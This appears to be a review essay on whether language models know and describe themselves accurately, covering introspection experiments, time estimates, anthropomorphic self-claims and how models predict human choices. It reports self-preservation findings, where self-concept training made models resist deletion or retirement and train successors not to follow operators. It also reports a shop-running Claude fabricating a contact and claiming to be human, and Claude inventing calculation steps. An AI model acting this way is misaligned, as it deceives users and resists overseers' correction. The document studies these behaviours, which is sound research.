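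Early in training, the model already chose well, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. After three times as much training, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state the weights. Atkinson and colleagues then estimated which parts of what the model had learned in training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. These parts overlapped more in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in models that didn't. This is evidence that the reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices.

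These preferences belonged to invented characters, though, and followed a simple formula the model had practised at length. The smaller Qwen3 models never reported them well, even after the same training. The experiment shows that a network can learn to report a tendency nobody has described to it, but not that an ordinary assistant has learned to do this for its own honesty or patience.

### Noticing a planted thought

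Researchers can also test a model's reports by changing its internal activity, because they then know what a correct report should mention. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for a comparison text, and added the difference to its activity in another conversation. Lindsey had told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" this way. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, something to do with loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named such injections about 20% of the time.

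The model reported the injection before it had written anything that could give the concept away, so it wasn't just reading its own output. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as its own choice.

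These results show that some reports depend on internal states. Lindsey warns that the model's other descriptions of the experience, such as a thought feeling unnaturally intense, may be made up. Injection also doesn't happen in normal use.

The models may not be able to distinguish an injection from other anomalies. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to detect real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They could not run the test on the Claude models from the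 original experiment.

A model may need very little self-knowledge to report accurately on its own activity. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. At the best setting, a model with no post-training answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But a simple statistical classifier that read the model's activity did better, and it beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could find it without any wider view of its own workings.

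A model's learned beliefs about AI also affect whether it reports an injection at all. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-32B almost always denied injections, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection. When they gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

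So a standard phrase such as "I have no inner states to report" can hide a signal that the network carries. But that signal is narrow. A model that detected every injected thought could still be completely wrong about whether it will abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

### A self-description affects more than what a model says

A self-description can influence what a model does even if it is generic or false. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on five answers to the question of what "I" refers to. The answers were the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the running process that handles the current conversation, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, and its preferences.

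Each version used 1,200 short exchanges that stated what the model was, what would count as the same individual, and when that individual would end. Hao and Ho used another model to check that no exchange stated or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgement. For example, the training text said that a model ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere, but it never said that this would be bad.

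They then described a maintainer who planned to delete the weights, end the process, retire the model family, or replace the goal or the preferences, and made clear that the change would not affect the model's work. Compared with the untrained models, each version more often rejected the plan that would end whatever it had learned to call "I". The increase was 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other plans fell more often than it rose, so the training had not simply made the models more resistant in general.

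The effects went further when the self a model identified with could exist in several places. The untrained models said that an identical copy was "me" less than 1% of the time, but those that identified with their weights said so 70% of the time. These models were also more willing to let a copy replace them, since their weights would survive, and approved in 74% of cases, up from 47%. They approved making a copy of themselves that had no practical use in 53% of cases, up from 15%.

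The untrained models set up their successor to follow its human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time. They trained the successor to be their own continuation about as often.

The models only chose between written options in imagined scenarios, and none tried to copy itself. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. But the results show that a self-description has effects well beyond the sentences a developer trains. The idea that one's own end is worth resisting must have come from outside those sentences, most likely from human writing, although the experiment didn't test this. Hao and Ho didn't ask the models about people, so the results don't show whether a new self-description also changes a model's view of human beings.

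### What is there to project?

Much of what models say about themselves is a somewhat flattering general theory of AI assistants. A model that treats a user as it would treat itself may be applying something it has read about chatbots, or one line of its prompt. "Projecting a self-description" is therefore a more accurate phrase than "projecting self-knowledge", since the description need not be specific to that model.

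Comparing two sister models will not reveal projection, however large the error, if both have learned the same theory of AI assistants and apply it to people. Changing a single model's self-description avoids this problem. It also makes sense to change what the model believes about AI assistants in general. If that shifts its view of people as much as changing its self-description does, the model was projecting a belief about AI assistants rather than one specifically about itself.

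A model needs only its own answer to a maths exercise to project its ability onto a class of students. That answer is also the one thing about itself that the model may be able to predict better than an outsider can.

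## Do models describe and judge themselves as if they were human?

A user may ask a model how long it will take to do a job, or how it reached a result. If the model has little information about itself, it can base its answer on what people have written about how they do almost every kind of job and how long they need. If that answer doesn't fit the model, the model has projected from people onto itself. But a model can also use human phrases without treating itself as human, and it can be wrong about itself for other reasons.

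### How long will this take you?

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks and asked them beforehand how many seconds each task would take. The tasks ranged from the easiest, a program that prints "hello world", to some as hard as a regular-expression engine (software that searches text for patterns). They also included summaries, logic puzzles and creative writing. Garikaparthi then timed the models from sending the request to receiving the full reply, which took between 1 and 90 seconds.

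| Model | Median of estimated time ÷ actual time | Correlation between estimated and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

With a ratio of 6.11, a model would estimate that a ten-second task takes about a minute. The two small open models did not overestimate overall, and their estimates had no significant relation to the true times. OLMo3's estimates were somewhat too long for easy tasks and much too short for very hard ones, where its typical estimate was 0.39 times the real duration. A model that guessed a middling figure for every task would produce the same pattern.

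Garikaparthi describes the long estimates from GPT-5 and GPT-4o as human-scale. This is an inference from their size, because the experiments timed only models. For some tasks, the estimates are probably far too short for a person. Even if a model took 90 seconds to write a regular-expression engine, an estimate six times too long would be nine minutes, and most programmers would need hours. GPT-5 may have started from a human duration and adjusted it too little, as in anchoring and adjustment. It may also have picked up a vague idea of how long chatbots take from people's descriptions of waiting for them.

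A model can't observe the right answer because it has no clock. Its prompt may include the current time, but while it writes, it can't measure its own speed or the time that has passed. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one) might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over the internet and 20 seconds on a home computer. Even a model that understood its own workings perfectly would need someone to tell it what hardware it was running on.

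This excuse doesn't apply when a model only has to say which of two tasks will take it longer, since the hardware affects both. The models did this almost perfectly for random pairs, but those pairs were easy because one task often took two to four times as long as the other, and a rule such as "code takes longer than summaries" was often enough. Garikaparthi therefore chose 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task labeled as harder finished sooner. For example, a "hard" programming task took 9.4 seconds and a "medium" logic puzzle took 10.1.

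GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 pairs right, while GPT-4o got 6 and the two small models got 5 each. Random guessing would score 2 or lower about 3% of the time, so GPT-5 seems to have judged duration by difficulty. But with four models tested, there was about a 12% chance that at least one would score this low by luck. Hard tasks also usually take models longer, so judging by difficulty isn't the same as judging by human standards.

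A better test would use tasks that take people and models very different amounts of time. Retyping a 3,000-word contract takes a typist about an hour, and deciding whether one of its clauses is enforceable might take a lawyer all afternoon. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning takes far longer to reproduce the contract than to answer "yes" or "no" about the clause. If the model predicted that the legal question would take it longer, it would be applying human durations to itself.

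The models' estimates weren't much better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated that it had taken 42 seconds on tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. Garikaparthi also tested agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a job in many steps. The six jobs included building a web page and tidying up old code. Estimates beforehand were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

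That last mistake is hard to explain as a model judging itself by human standards, since few people could build a web page in 30 seconds. It looks more like the popular idea that computers do everything instantly. The study doesn't cover the models OpenAI has released since GPT-5, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The results show that the tested models were badly wrong about their own speed, but only suggest that this was partly because they relied on how long people take.

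### Adding 36 and 59

A model can't time itself, but it adds numbers in the same network that writes its explanations, so it might seem better able to describe how it adds than how fast it works. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

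Children learn at school to add the units first. Six plus nine is 15, so they write down the 5 and carry the 1. They then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

Claude instead used several paths at the same time. One roughly estimated the total, and another worked out only its last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. According to a review of that paper, one component works like a lookup-table entry. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5.

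The network then combines the results. If the rough path puts the total between 91 and 99 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. Claude doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, since the rough estimate already accounts for it.

When asked how it had worked out the answer, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Nobody had written down a method suited to a neural network that it could copy.

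This is the clearest example of a model giving a human account of its own working, because researchers could compare the account with the process. But Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The comparison can't completely rule out a further step that resembles carrying.

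Claude may also have taken the question as a request for a method. When a pupil asks a maths teacher "How did you get 95?", the teacher may explain carrying even if they knew the answer at a glance, because the pupil needs a method they can use. If Claude understood the question this way, its answer was good teaching and involved no mistake about itself.

Claude's accounts of its own calculations may be unreliable more generally. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes said it had done a calculation, but researchers found no sign of one. When they hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. For the square root of 0.64, however, the steps it wrote did match its internal activity. So Claude may describe the school method because it can't report how it adds and falls back on the explanation it has read most often. This would still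 be human-to-self projection if Claude offered the explanation as a description of itself, but Claude wouldn't have to believe that its mind generally works like a person's.

### Claims to a body and a past

A model never had a childhood, so researchers can count how often it falsely claims one without tracing its internal activity. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked for 14 human-like behaviours in four chat models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large). Ten were ways a model might describe itself, such as claiming a body, emotions, a family or personal memories. The other four were ways of relating to the user, such as showing empathy.

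They wrote 120 questions to provoke these behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each one to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout. Gemini 1.5 Pro also played the user and kept each conversation going for five turns. This produced 960 conversations and 4,800 replies for each model tested. Three models then judged the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. One of the judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also among the models tested. For pronouns such as "I" and "we", they used a simple word count.

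Only two behaviours, validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions) and the use of first-person pronouns, appeared in more than half of all four models' replies. Neither implies that the model thinks it is human. Claims to a body were much less common. In extra tests of GPT-4o and Mistral Large, they were the rarest of the four categories, behind relationship-building, claims to inner states and claims to be a person. This was true even when first-person pronouns were not counted as claims to be a person. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from mentioning a family or childhood but encourages them to be friendly.

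The rarer claims can be detailed. In a sample conversation, a user who feels anxious at parties asks how the model deals with uncomfortable situations. The model replies that deep breaths have helped, that it sometimes sets a goal of having one short conversation, and that it steps outside for a few minutes when things get too much. The model accepts the question's premise that it goes to places where it might feel uncomfortable.

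Testing only a model's first reply would miss many of these claims. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after that reply. Once a model had described itself in human terms, it was more likely to do so again in its next reply, especially if it had claimed a body or an inner state.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether their counts matched how people see a chatbot. They had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to be either very human-like or less so. The very human-like version averaged 4 on a five-point scale of human-likeness and the other averaged 3.25, so the benchmark measures behavior that affects how human-like a chatbot seems to users. It doesn't test whether a model that mentions its childhood represents itself as having had one, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

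### "We humans"

A model can also imply that it is a person without inventing a life story. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models followed nine rules for chatbots' social behavior. One rule forbids wording that includes the model among humans, such as "we humans" or "our emotions", but allows "we" when it refers to working together, as in "we can fix this". Another forbids invented personal details, and a third forbids claims to have feelings, although polite phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" don't count. Users can suspend these rules by asking for role-play.

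The benchmark has 969 opening messages, based on real conversations with ChatGPT. Users wrote 322 of them, and a model rewrote the rest to make them more likely to provoke a violation. Each message is checked against one or more rules, for a total of 3,147 checks. Huang and colleagues also tested some of the models on 229 longer conversations, where a model failed a check if it broke the rule in any reply.

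| Model | Checks failed on opening messages | Checks failed in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 55.6% | 67.0% |

The researchers selected messages that had already led at least one model to break a rule, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. They also don't measure how often models project human traits onto themselves, because some rules cover behavior such as flattery and trying to prolong the conversation, which a model could do while being clear that it is a machine. The rules on human pronouns, invented details and emotions are the most relevant, and they account for about 27% of the checks on opening messages.

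On human pronouns alone, Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate of the 26 models, 39 percentage points below the highest. Topic also made a big difference. When users wrote about parenting, which fewer than 7% of the messages covered, the models failed the pronoun check 92% of the time on average. Invented personal details can be much rarer. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed 4.9% of the checks for them.

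Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the replies, including its own. On a sample of 20 replies, two people agreed with each other 95% of the time about whether the pronouns implied humanity, and Claude agreed with them 87.5% of the time. Using GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge changed the overall rates but barely changed how the models ranked.

Huang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 reason for up to 10,000 tokens before replying, but its overall failure rate stayed at about 31%, and its rate of invented details rose slightly, to 5.9%. If the model broke these rules through carelessness, the extra reasoning might have helped. Either the model didn't use it to check its claims about itself, or it did not identify a problem with them.

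### The shopkeeper in a blazer

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and messaged customers on Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude began to act as if it were a person.

On 31 March, Claude invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, Claude threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

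Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. Claude then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually Claude noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. After giving employees this explanation, Claude stopped claiming to be a person.

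Claude's instructions described it as "a digital agent" that could have humans at Andon Labs do physical work for it. But they also described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. Its account describes Claude as "roleplaying as a real human" in one place and as "hallucinating that it is a real person" in another, which are different explanations.

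### Why do models talk like this?

The simplest explanation is that models imitate human writing. Most advice about children comes from people who have been children, and much of it from parents, so it probably includes sentences such as "we all lose our patience sometimes." This would help explain why parenting questions led to so many human pronouns. Models can also imitate the user. In a message on the *Eudaimonia* project page, a user tells the chatbot that its smile keeps them alive. Grok 4 had received only text, but it replied that the user's smile brought it joy, which may have just been a way of returning the compliment.

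Imitation explains where the words come from, but not what role they play once the model has learned them. They may be just a convention. A nurse who asks "How are we feeling today?" isn't claiming to share the patient's illness, and a model's "we" may be equally harmless. Huang and colleagues exclude some of the most obvious conventions from their counts for this reason.

If human phrases are mostly conventions, developers should be able to remove them without changing much else. Grok's overall failure rate fell from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 in 19 months. This shows that a developer's models can change a great deal in this respect, but not what changed inside them. Grok-4.7 may have a more accurate picture of itself, or it may only have learned to avoid phrases such as "our emotions", in which case it could still expect to get tired.

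Role-play goes further than a convention, because the model keeps up a character and adds details that fit. This is consistent with how human-like claims cluster in the conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues studied. A model that has said it goes to parties has to say something consistent when the user asks about them. Role-play also fits the shopkeeper case, since Marks and colleagues treat even the normal Assistant as a character, and a shop owner with a home office is usually a person. Claude kept to its story when employees gave it good evidence that the story was false, and gave it up after finding an ending that made sense within it.

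People with false beliefs also invent explanations when someone challenges them, though, so Claude's behaviour fits a mistaken self-model too. On this view, Claude represents itself, at least for a time, as something that can wear a blazer. The timing results might have a similar cause if GPT-5 represents itself as working at roughly human speed. But a mistaken self-model should affect many different answers and decisions, and most of the evidence so far consists of single statements.

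### When does a figure of speech become an error?

An astronomer who says that the sun rises at six doesn't believe that it goes around the Earth, and won't plan a space mission as if it did. Similarly, when a model describes itself in human terms, the phrase is a figure of speech if nothing else the model does depends on it. If the phrase's literal meaning changes the model's decisions, the model has made an error about itself.

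Asking a model directly whether it is human is a weak test. Most assistants will say they are AI systems, but a model may have learned this answer in post-training without applying it anywhere else. The shopkeeper's instructions described it as a digital agent, and it still offered to make deliveries.

Decisions are more informative, as in the example of the assistant that promises code in two weeks. Suppose an agent has ten minutes to write a report, and a thorough analysis would take it two minutes. If it overestimates as much as GPT-5 typically did, it will expect the analysis to take about twelve minutes, and may skip it or hand it to a faster but weaker model. Garikaparthi points out that agents have to make such choices, but the experiments measured only the models' estimates. To show that a bad decision came from relying on human durations, a researcher would also need tasks like the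 contract and the legal question, which people and models do at very different relative speeds.

The addition finding suggests a similar test. People tend to make more mistakes in sums that involve a lot of carrying. A researcher could find two sets of sums, one with carrying and one without, that a model gets wrong equally often, then charge the model a small fee to use a calculator. If the model pays for help with 4,867 + 3,765 but not with 4,132 + 3,765, its false description of how it adds may be guiding its choice. If it treats the two sums alike, the description probably affects only its explanations to users.

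For claims about feelings or a body, the researcher can look for plans that make sense only for a person. Suppose an agent has been testing a program all day, and at 11 p.m. it has to decide whether to run the last twenty tests now or in the morning. The user has gone to bed and doesn't need to approve anything. If the agent postpones the tests so that it can return with fresh eyes, it may be treating itself as something that gets tired. The researcher should also ask the agent when an ordinary testing script should run the same tests. If it would let the script run overnight but postpones its own work, it isn't just scheduling everything for office hours.

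Claude's confusion as shopkeeper did affect its actions, since it tried to email security. The delivery would have been a better test. Claude could pay Andon Labs for physical work, so failing to book someone because it planned to carry the goods itself would have been a serious mistake. Anthropic doesn't report any such decision.

Even a missed delivery wouldn't show whether Claude believed it was a person or was playing one. A model that acts out a role with real email and real money can do the same damage as one with a false belief. To tell them apart, a researcher could use the approach of Smolin and Wilder, who looked for beliefs that stayed stable across differently worded questions, decisions and bets. The researcher would give the model an unrelated job with no character attached and see whether it still planned to go somewhere in person. If it didn't, the developer could probably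 fix the problem by rewriting the shopkeeper's instructions. Otherwise, the developer would have to change what the model has learned about itself.

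## Do models assume that people reason as they do?

An employer might ask a model which of two pension funds staff will choose. Staff may not pick the fund with the higher average return. If the model works out which fund is better and assumes that staff will do the same, it may be projecting its own way of deciding onto them. Researchers have looked for this error mainly in gambles and number games, where they can calculate a rational answer and compare it with the model's own choice, its prediction of people's choices, and people's actual choices.

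### Predicting which gamble people will take

The expected value of a gamble is the average amount it would pay over many plays. A ticket with a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $50, so someone who cared only about the average would choose it over a certain $40. Many people would take the $40, and that isn't necessarily a mistake, since a certain $40 may be worth more to them than a chance of $100. Expected value is still a common standard for rational choice.

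Liu and colleagues took 9,831 choices between gambles, each faced by at least 15 people, from a large psychology dataset. They described them to models from 2024 and asked which option a person would take. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that option and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

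The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is a little misleading, because GPT-4o had to name one option while the human figure was the share of people who chose each. Even if most people always took the option with the higher expected value, the size of the majority would vary, keeping the correlation below 1. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o for a percentage, its answers still correlated at 0.85 with expected value and only 0.58 with people's choices.

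Most of the effect appeared only when the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with expected value and 0.60 with real choices. With reasoning, the correlations rose to 0.93 and 0.64. So reasoning led the model to predict much more rational choices, but its predictions were hardly more accurate. The model may have used its reasoning to work out the best choice, then assumed that the person would make the same one.

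However, the prompt may have encouraged this, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received." Taken literally, that is a good reason to predict the option with the higher average payoff. The human participants earned a bonus of 10% of what they won, so they had a reason to want more money, but not necessarily the highest average. Running the same experiment without that phrase would better test what models assume by default.

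When researchers asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices, its predictions followed expected value less closely than its predictions for people. They also correlated better with real human choices (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55). GPT-4o could therefore simulate a less calculating chooser, but didn't do so when predicting people's choices.

### Did the models learn this from people?

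In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues reversed the task and asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices. They took the material from a 2017 study by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues. Suppose one person takes a bag that holds a single black candy and leaves behind a bag with four candies of other colours. Another person takes the only bag available, which holds four candies, one of them black. The first choice is much better evidence that the person likes black candies.

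Jern's participants ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Liu and colleagues had models compare the choices two at a time and built a ranking from the results. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from a mathematical model that assumes people generally choose what they like best. So people interpret other people's choices as if those choices were rational, even though their own often depart from expected value.

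Liu and colleagues conclude that models share people's expectations of each other, which differ from how people really act. If so, GPT-4o may have copied a human belief instead of projecting.

The match of 0.97 is weak evidence for copying, though. A model that worked out the rational ranking without any influence from human opinion would also match people very closely. A version of the experiment with electric shocks is more informative, because there the human ranking was further from the rational rankings. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking but at most 0.74 with the rational ones, which suggests that it had learned something from people.

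Interpreting a choice is also a different task from predicting one, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the 9,831 gambles. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves. When people avoided a risk, they expected others to avoid it too, but less strongly. So people's predictions err in the same direction as GPT-4o's, but nobody knows whether they err as much on these gambles. If people's predictions also had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, copying would be enough to explain GPT-4o's predictions. If the correlation were 0.6, the model's additional rationality would have come from somewhere else, perhaps from its own way of choosing. The formula that separates projection from copying requires this figure.

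### How do models choose for themselves?

A model can project rational choice onto people only if it chooses rationally itself. Liu and colleagues also asked four of the models which gamble they would take, again having them reason step by step.

| Model | Correlation of its predictions for people with expected value | Correlation of its own choices with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.52 |
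| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The more rational a model's own choices were, the more rational it predicted people's choices would be. Projection would produce this pattern, but so would differences in arithmetic skill. A model has to calculate expected values both to choose rationally and to predict that a person will, and a weaker model will make more mistakes in both tasks.

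Newer models are even more consistent in their own choices, at least if they were trained to reason at length before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. For leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between their choices and always taking the higher expected payoff was between 0.86 and 1. For leading chat models such as GPT-4.1 it was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. The human figure is probably low because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to ignore expected value. But the chat models weren't much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest of the leading models, at 0.42.

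Ge and colleagues suspect that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B chose like the other chat models, while a version trained for mathematics came much closer to maximising the expected payoff. Such pairs would suit a test of projection because they resemble the two sister models in the invented classroom example. If models project, the mathematical version should also predict more calculated choices from people than the chat version does. Ge and colleagues measured only the models' own choices, not their predictions about people.

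Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, followed this trend through several generations of OpenAI models. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens, then worked out what guaranteed amount the model would find as attractive as the gamble. The lower this amount, the more cautious the model. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and the last figure is perfectly risk-neutral on the researchers' scale.

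GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answers no matter how the researchers worded the question. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they more often just calculate the expected value. A model has no use for tokens or dollars, so it may treat "Which would you choose?" as a maths question.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was more cautious than the other leading models, and its answers depended more on how the researchers asked. For instance, the certain amount it treated as equal to the gamble changed by about 1.5 tokens when they presented all the certain amounts together instead of one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

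Among older models, the more advanced ones weren't always more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models from 2024 and earlier. On questions about preferences, including choices between gambles, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and Claude 2 to only one. On questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. Many of these questions come from famous papers, so the models may have recalled what people usually answer. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce this risk.

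Claude Opus 5's caution could help researchers tell whether it assumes that people are like itself or that they are rational. GPT-5.6 takes whichever option has the higher expected value, so it would make the same prediction under either assumption. Suppose a researcher finds that Claude Opus 5 turns down lottery tickets even when they cost slightly less than they pay on average. It should predict that people will refuse the tickets if it projects its own caution onto them, and that they will buy the tickets if it assumes they are rational. The second prediction would be right, because although people usually avoid risk in even gambles, they like small chances of large prizes, which is one reason they buy lottery tickets.

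### How far ahead do other people think?

In the guessing game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who thinks the others will all guess 33 guesses 22, and one more step of reasoning leads to 15. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all end up at zero. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a point where no player would gain by changing their guess alone.

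Most people stop reasoning long before they reach zero. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, students guessed about 37 on average, and none chose zero. To win against them, a player had to reason about one step further than they did. The game therefore tests what a player believes about other people's reasoning.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the game that researchers had already run with people. Each model guessed 50 times per version. The prompt described the opponents, for example as first-year students, angry people, or the audience at a game theory conference. The table gives the average guesses in three 18-player versions and the best reply, which is the guess that would exactly hit the target if the other 17 players' guesses had the same average as the human guesses.

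| | Students from various faculties | First-year economics students | Audience at game theory conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best reply | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 | 22.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 | 41.8 | 37.8 |

Every model except Llama guessed lower than people did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate their opponents' sophistication. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lose because they expect people to be more logical than they are.

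But a guess below the human average doesn't in itself show that a model has overestimated people, because a player has to guess below the average to win. Judged against the best reply, which is a fairer standard, all four models overestimated the students from various faculties, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. They overestimated the conference audiences much more. Perhaps the models assumed that anyone who knows the theory plays by it, whereas real game theorists also know that others in the room may not choose zero. With the first-year economists, however, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude guessed above the best reply, so they slightly underestimated those students.

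The instructions make even this comparison uncertain. The prompt told the models that they were in the same group as their opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. Some models took this as a role to play. When the opponents had low scores on a test of reflective thinking, Claude wrote that it also had a low score and tended to go with its first instinct, then guessed 35. The guess of 23.7 for the first-year economists is too low if the model is imitating a typical student, because it should then be close to the students' average, but too high if the model is trying to beat them.

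The models also changed their guesses a great deal depending on their opponents. In the two-thirds game, Claude guessed 41.9 on average against low scorers on the reflective thinking test and 6.7 against high scorers. A model that assumed everyone reasons as it does would guess about the same against both. Claude must have used some knowledge about different kinds of people, although the role-play may have exaggerated the difference.

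The models also weren't perfectly rational players. In a game with only two players, the lower number always wins. If the players guess 10 and 40, for example, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. Zero is therefore the best guess, whatever the opponent does. The five models' average guesses in the two-player games ranged from about 10 to 46. Most people don't choose zero either. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of professionals at conferences on economics or the psychology of decisions did.

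### Do models think people are less rational than AI?

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used simpler instructions and many more models, including some released in 2025. Each of 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three types of opponent: "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you" (4,200 trials in total). The prompt asked the model how it would maximise its chances of winning and didn't give it a human role.

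Twenty-one models clearly distinguished people from AI, with a median guess of 20 against people and zero against AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models. For instance, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 in all three conditions, and Claude 3 Haiku guessed 33. GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed zero, even against people.

This is compatible with Alekseenko and colleagues' finding that models rank people below AI. A model can rank people below itself and still overestimate them, as the one in the classroom example did with the students.

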